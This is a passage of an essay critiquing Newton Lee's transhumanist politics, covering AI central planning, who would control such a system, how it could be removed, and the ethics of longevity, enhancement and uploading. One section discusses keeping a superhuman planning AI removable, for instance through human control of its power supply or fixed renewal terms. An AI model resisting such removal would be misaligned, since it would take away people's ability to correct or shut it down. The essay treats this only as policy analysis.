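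In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) reply that Lange misunderstood the problem. A faster computer can process data that already exist, but some of the knowledge a planner needs emerges only when people exchange things they own. A family may not know how much it would give up for a larger flat until it has to choose. Davidson similarly argues that AI can collect information but cannot obtain the knowledge people produce by acting in a particular situation.

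Part of Davidson's case is out of date. He wrote in 2024 that all existing AI was narrow, or built for specific tasks, but today's systems do skilled work in many fields. The party's plan for full automation also suggests a better reply than Lange's. If machines did all the work, they would hold the practical knowledge that Hayek attributed to workers and managers, and they could send it to a central planner almost instantly.

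The planner would still need to know what consumers want most. Where everything is free, people can ask for anything, so the planner would learn little about their priorities from their requests. The planner could give everyone the same number of tokens and adjust the price of each good until demand matched supply. This might work, but the tokens would be a form of money, and goods would have prices again.

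*Max*, a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing power, also keeps prices. If Max set production quantities, the people carrying out its orders would still have reasons to mislead it, as people did under earlier planners. In the more promising version, Max leaves markets in place and adds taxes and subsidies, so that a polluting factory, for example, pays for the damage it does. The best argument for an AI-run economy therefore undermines the party's plan to abolish money.

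### Setting the goals and removing the machine

Even if the computer could plan perfectly, someone would have to choose its goals. The party's platform promises "even distribution", while the 2020 TechBullion article says that under Equalism people would receive goods "according to their needs". These aims conflict, because someone with diabetes needs insulin and most other people don't. Deciding which needs count, and how much, is a large part of politics. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* criticises a tradition of futurist thought for treating technology as a way out of political and ethical disputes. This criticism fits the platform well, because a supercomputer could end the dispute over fairness only by enforcing one side's answer.

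Carvalho's main worry is "who controls those who control the AI". He describes a possible disaster in which a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy and become part of the security state. In the past, elites depended on ordinary people's work, which gave those people some bargaining power. If machines did that work, elites would have little reason to pay for public education or support a basic income, and democratic institutions could break down. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast. But full automation, which the party wants, would remove the dependence that he thinks protects ordinary people.

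Some transhumanists share this concern. David Wood's *The Oligarch Control Problem* (written as dw2, 2025) says that the danger from the few people who will control very advanced AI deserves as much attention as the danger from AI itself.

Supporters of Equalism could answer that they would abolish the private ownership that makes such oligarchs possible. But engineers and officials would still have access to the system, and a single system that controlled all goods and all policing would be more worth seizing than any company. The free-market foundation FEE reports that Acemoglu once suggested that the main obstacle to planning by AI might be corruption rather than feasibility.

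Voters can dismiss a government, and soldiers and civil servants can refuse its orders. The party's eight points include no way to remove the supercomputers, and full automation would leave few human staff to disobey them. People would need some other safeguard, such as human control of the power supply or a fixed term after which the system shut down unless voters renewed it. It would have to work against a machine that was better at planning than people are.

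*Liberty by Design* offers an alternative in which people stay in charge, and legislatures and courts use AI to oversee a government that also uses it. This would keep the AI advisers Lee wants, and machines could even draft judgments for human judges to approve. But the overseers would have to understand their own AI's advice well enough to reject it, and the government in the yogurt story could not do that.

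## Enhancing humans: Lee's reasons, his picture of the future and the ethics

Lee's boldest claim for human enhancement is that transhumanism is "the existential solution to the long-term survival of the human race". The statement appears on the unsigned page at the front of the Handbook and in Lee's profile on IAmTranshuman, a transhumanist website, under a heading about why he is a transhumanist. Although someone else may have compiled the profile, the statement is much more likely to be Lee's own view than if it appeared only in the book's publicity.

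### Which dangers enhancement would remove

In his 2016 chapter *Google Versus Death*, Lee writes that dinosaurs, Neanderthals and Denisovans (relatives of the Neanderthals) died out because they "did not evolve and adapt fast enough". He thinks humans will die out too if they carry on as they are. People could use technology to change themselves within one generation, while natural selection takes many.

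The dinosaurs are a poor example, because no large animal could have adapted in time to the asteroid that killed them. People can instead try to push an asteroid off course, which requires good rockets but no changes to the human body. Lee's slides show the American teams working on this.

Most of the other threats in the chapter are similar. Besides nuclear weapons and climate change, Lee lists a huge earthquake off the Pacific coast, crumbling bridges and gas pipes, a hurricane striking Houston's refineries, and bacteria that no antibiotic can kill. His remedies include earthquake warnings, maps of rising seas, renewable energy and volunteers who rescue surplus fruit. All are sensible, but none involves enhancing anyone, so this part of the chapter gives little support to transhumanism.

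Enhancement would help most against disease. Lee predicts that nanobots, robots about the size of molecules, will recognise and destroy germs that no immune system has encountered. People with that protection would have much less to fear from a natural or engineered plague. But a machine that can enter any body and kill chosen cells would also make a dangerous weapon.

Enhancement might also help people live away from Earth, so that a disaster here would not kill everyone. Lee lists the oceans, orbit, Mars and other planets as future homes, and bodies that resist radiation would be useful on Mars. His Handbook chapter on cyborgs also begins with space, but the works he cites there have little to do with survival. They cover remote-controlled cockroaches, an artist with a camera implanted in his head and a drummer with a robotic third arm.

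Nuclear war and climate change are harder cases for Lee because they come from human decisions. A stronger immune system won't stop a president from launching missiles, so enhancement would have to change how people behave to remove these dangers.

### Rivals, partners and growing pains

Lee does not appear to offer enhancement as a defence against advanced AI, though many people would argue that humans must become smarter or merge with computers to avoid being left behind by machines. His 2017 essay quotes Hawking's fear that slow biological evolution will hold humans back, but his slides never present AI as a rival that people must match. His 2016 list of threats doesn't include AI, and in the same chapter he recommends gene editing and implants for health reasons. Trying to keep pace with machines would also fit badly with his suggestion that humanity might be better off not in charge.

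He does want people to work with machines. His example, on a slide headed "Human-machine symbiosis", is Foldit, a computer game about proteins. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Players bend and twist the chain on screen and earn more points for shapes with lower estimated energy, because natural proteins tend to settle into such shapes.

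According to Lee, players in September 2011 took less than 10 days to "decipher an AIDS-causing virus" that had puzzled scientists for 15 years. News reports gave the same two figures, but the players actually modelled one of the virus's proteins, an enzyme it needs to multiply. It was a monkey virus, not HIV, and causes a disease like AIDS. Scientists already had X-ray measurements of the enzyme but needed a good guess at its shape to interpret them. The players supplied that guess, and the scientists used it to work out the structure.

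The players and the computer still worked well together. The computer could score a shape instantly, while people could see that a fold looked wrong and were willing to lose points for a while to fix it. But the players had ordinary brains, so their success shows the value of well-designed software, not of enhancement. The players also soon became unnecessary, because by the early 2020s DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins without them. Lee himself had written in 2016 that no job is safe from automation in the long run, and that must include the human's role in a symbiosis.

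Lee's third reason is that humanity needs to grow up. His slides on "Humanity's growing pains" pair obesity with starvation, and a united world at peace with a divided one at war. This reason does address the dangers that come from human decisions, as Hassabis hoped a leap in AI would do. It depends on technology making people behave better, which Lee suggests it could do by letting them live much longer.

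### A thousand more years

Lee asks what you would do with a thousand more years to live, a variation on the common question of what you would do with one day left. The number has some basis in an estimate by Caleb Finch, a scientist who studies ageing, whom Lee quotes in the 2016 chapter. Finch says that if people kept the death rate of a 15-year-old in a rich country, about 0.05 percent a year, their median lifespan would be about 1,200 years. At that rate, the median would actually be nearer 1,400 years, and a person would have a 61 percent chance of living another thousand years (0.9995 to the power of 1,000). Curing diseases one at a time would achieve far less. Lee also quotes Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who says that curing cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy.

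Lee argues that people with such long lives might protect the environment and prevent wars instead of leaving the world's problems to the next generation. A simple calculation supports this. If the chance of a nuclear war is one in a thousand each year, someone with 40 years left has about a 4 percent chance of seeing one, but over a thousand years the chance is about 63 percent. Even a selfish person who expected to live that long would have a strong reason to work for disarmament.

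People might not act on that reason. Many 20-year-olds smoke, though they can expect to be alive when the damage appears. Lee also admits that long life could make people less willing to risk death to save someone else. For example, a firefighter who expected to live another thousand years might well refuse to enter a burning house.

Lee illustrates the danger with King Hezekiah, who begged God for mercy when he was dying and was given 15 more years. Hezekiah used the time to show off his wealth to the Babylonians, and he fathered Manasseh, who became king at 12 and did great evil. When Hezekiah was told that disaster would follow, he consoled himself that there would be peace in his own lifetime. In the chapter, Lee calls this indifference "the worst part". The slides mention only Hezekiah's pride and his son.

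The story can be read in Lee's favour. Hezekiah's fifteen extra years were enough to make him proud, but he died about a century before the result, Babylon's destruction of Jerusalem. With a thousand more years, he would have had to live through it. Manasseh is a more serious problem for Lee. According to the Bible, he reigned for 55 years, longer than any other king of Judah, until he died. A tyrant who did not age might rule for centuries. Lee could answer from the Second Book of Chronicles, where Manasseh repents after years of wrongdoing. Longer lives would give bad rulers more time to improve, but their subjects would have to endure them in the meantime.

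Two films on the slides raise the question of what extra life is for. In *In Time* (2011), people stop ageing at 25 and pay for everything with their remaining time. The hero gives some of his to a friend, who drinks himself to death. Lee concludes that longevity "loses its luster" if life has no purpose. The film also suggests that longer life could be shared unequally, a point Lee does not draw from it. Its rich characters own centuries, while the poor may die before the end of the day. Lee introduces the film by saying that time does not discriminate by socioeconomic status, which isn't true even now, since rich Americans live years longer than poor ones.

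The other film is *Ghost in the Shell* (2017), in which a detective teases a colleague about his artificial liver: "You got enhanced so you can drink more?" Lee quotes the line without comment. The point is probably that an enhancement can make it easier to continue a habit it ought to cure. A new liver might have saved the drinker in *In Time*, but he would probably have kept drinking.

Many people don't want to live forever. Lee cites a 2011 survey in which only 15 percent did, and quotes the journalist Bryan Appleyard, who thinks people would grow "excruciatingly bored" of being themselves. Lee replies that boredom often comes from failing to reinvent oneself, and that there are always more books to read and places to see. This is a good reply for curious people with money and good health. He makes a better one when he suggests that people ask whether they want someone *else* to live forever,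 such as a child or a friend. Several of his colleagues had died, among them the computer scientist Randy Pausch, at 47. Few people who would refuse immortality for themselves would think 47 years enough for a friend.

### The future society

On a slide about the makeup of future society, Lee lists:

- "regular human beings and the Amish";
- genetically enhanced people;
- designer babies, whose parents have chosen some of their genes;
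- cyborgs, who have machine parts in their bodies;
- human-shaped robots with artificial general intelligence;
- uploaded minds, which would run on computers after a hypothetical transfer from human brains.

The next slide gives his ideal for this mixture, the *Star Trek* motto "Infinite Diversity in Infinite Combinations". Lee wants these groups to live together, and he puts ordinary people first.

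Lee does not explain how they would share power. Uploaded minds are the hardest case, because a computer could copy them. If each copy could vote, a candidate could copy himself a million times before an election, but if copies couldn't vote, many thinking beings would live under laws they had no part in making. Designer babies raise a different problem because they can't agree to the changes their parents choose. No child agrees to its genes, though, and few people would object if parents removed a gene for a fatal disease. The objection is much stronger when parents choose a trait to suit their own ambitions.

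The Amish, Lee's example, live with limited technology inside a much more powerful society, which suggests that unenhanced people could do the same. But the Amish can live this way partly because American law protects their way of life. The Supreme Court, for example, let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Unenhanced people in the society Lee imagines might likewise depend on the goodwill of more capable neighbours.

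Lee tries to make enhancement seem less strange by saying "we are all transhumanists in varying degrees", since people already use pacemakers and antibiotics. This stretches the word "transhumanist" too far. A pacemaker restores a normal heartbeat, and a patient can want one without wanting to live for a thousand years. Vaccines help his case more, because they give healthy people new resistance to disease. The line between treatment and enhancement is blurred, but someone can accept vaccines and still reject designer babies.

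### Christian transhumanism

IAmTranshuman also reports that Lee identifies as a Christian transhumanist. Some people see this as a contradiction. Gideon Lee (2021), in *Born Human Again*, a Christian critique of transhumanism, notes that Max More, one of the movement's founders, regards it as a nonreligious philosophy of life. Supporters see a natural connection between Christianity and transhumanism. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Christ and Transhumanism* presents medicine as part of the fight against sickness that Christ began, though it says that longevity research is not resurrection.

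Newton Lee's version relies heavily on the Bible. His slides trace the word "transhuman" to Dante's *Paradise*, where he takes it to mean changing the human body into immortal flesh. In the 2016 chapter, Lee treats the ages in Genesis, such as Adam's 930 years, as biological data. He suggests that mutations after Eden, the Flood and the Exodus each shortened human life, and that finding the mechanism could help longevity research. No genetic evidence supports this, and ancient skeletons don't come from people who lived for 900 years, so looking for these mutations would almost certainly waste a researcher's time.

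The passages also raise a theological problem for Lee. In one, God keeps Adam from the tree of life so that he will not live forever, and in another, God limits human life to 120 years. A Christian who wants to live for a thousand years should explain why that isn't defiance. Hezekiah's story is a partial answer, because he asked for more life and God granted it. Christians also use medicine without thinking that every illness is a punishment they must accept.

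Gideon Lee raises another objection under the heading "Virtues Cannot be Engineered". He argues that the Genetic Virtue Project, a proposal to use genetics to make people morally better, could change only behaviour or traits, never produce holiness. This objection matters a great deal to a Christian who hopes to become holy, but less to Newton Lee's hope of preventing wars. If gene editing made people less violent, their neighbours would be safer even if nobody became holy. However, nobody knows how to edit kindness into a person, and a government that learned how might choose to make people obedient instead.

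### The price and who pays it

In a two-page review, *Newton Lee (ed.): The Transhumanism Handbook*, Ana Bazac (2022) accepts that people can now hope for longer and more capable lives, but asks what they must sacrifice and what limits the process must accept as a result. Her question is a good test for super longevity. If 8 billion people had Finch's death rate of 0.05 percent, about 4 million would die each year. To keep the population steady, they could have only 4 million babies a year, about 3 percent of the present number. People could still have two children each on average, but their lives would average 2,000 years, so only about one person in a thousand could have a child in any one year.

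Lee acknowledges that ending death would force society to rethink overpopulation, food and pensions. But he mentions these problems while explaining why few people want to live forever, and adds that most people dislike change, which explains their reluctance but doesn't address their concerns. His slide of future homes suggests one answer, which is that people could settle the oceans or Mars. But if the birth rate stayed at today's level, more than 120 million people would have to leave the land every year. Uploaded minds would need no farmland, which may be the best reason for Lee to include them.

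The price of enhancement is a more immediate problem. The Day's *the oldest man on earth dies aged 113* quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warns that humanity could split into "biological castes" if only the very rich can buy longer lives. The publisher's description of Lee's Handbook calls transhumanism the most inclusive ideology, open to everyone regardless of socioeconomic status. But people who are welcome in the movement may still be unable to afford the treatments. Lee knows how expensive treatment can be, since his 2016 chapter reports new drugs that cost from $50,000 to well over $100,000 a year.

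Lee's party would make healthcare free, and Equalism would share out resources evenly. A less radical reply is that treatments usually become cheaper, as antibiotics did. This reply works well for a pill that adds ten healthy years, because latecomers can still catch up, but less well for higher intelligence. The first families with higher intelligence could use it to gain wealth and political office, and might then see little reason to help others catch up.

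### Ordinary people and their successors

The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, accuses parts of the technology industry of wanting a new species to replace ours. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for plans to eliminate biology entirely, by uploading minds or building AI to replace people. Lee's slide includes uploaded minds and human-like AI, but the charge is an unfair description of what he wants, because the slide also includes ordinary human beings and he never says that they should disappear.

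Lee compares unenhanced humanity to the Neanderthals and calls transhumanism "the next logical step" in human evolution. His central claim implies that people must be enhanced to survive, which would leave the regular human beings on his slide with no future. If they can survive as they are, enhancement isn't necessary for survival. Lee's best reply would be that enhanced people will protect everyone else, but then ordinary people's survival would depend on whether the enhanced were kind as well as clever.

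Torres also denies that uploading would let anyone survive. Computers could run two copies of your mind, one in France and one in China, but you can't be in both places at once. If both copies were you and one stopped, you would be both alive and dead. Torres therefore thinks neither copy would be you. The argument is strong when there are two copies, but a defender of uploading could say that a single upload that gradually replaced the brain would continue the same life. Nobody knows whether that is right, so anyone who destroyed their brain to upload would risk dying.

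Lee presents all these changes together on his slide, but people don't have to accept them all. Istvan, for example, wants very long lives without superintelligence. A society could fund research on ageing and refuse to build machines that outthink everyone, though ordinary people would still have to live with enhanced neighbours.
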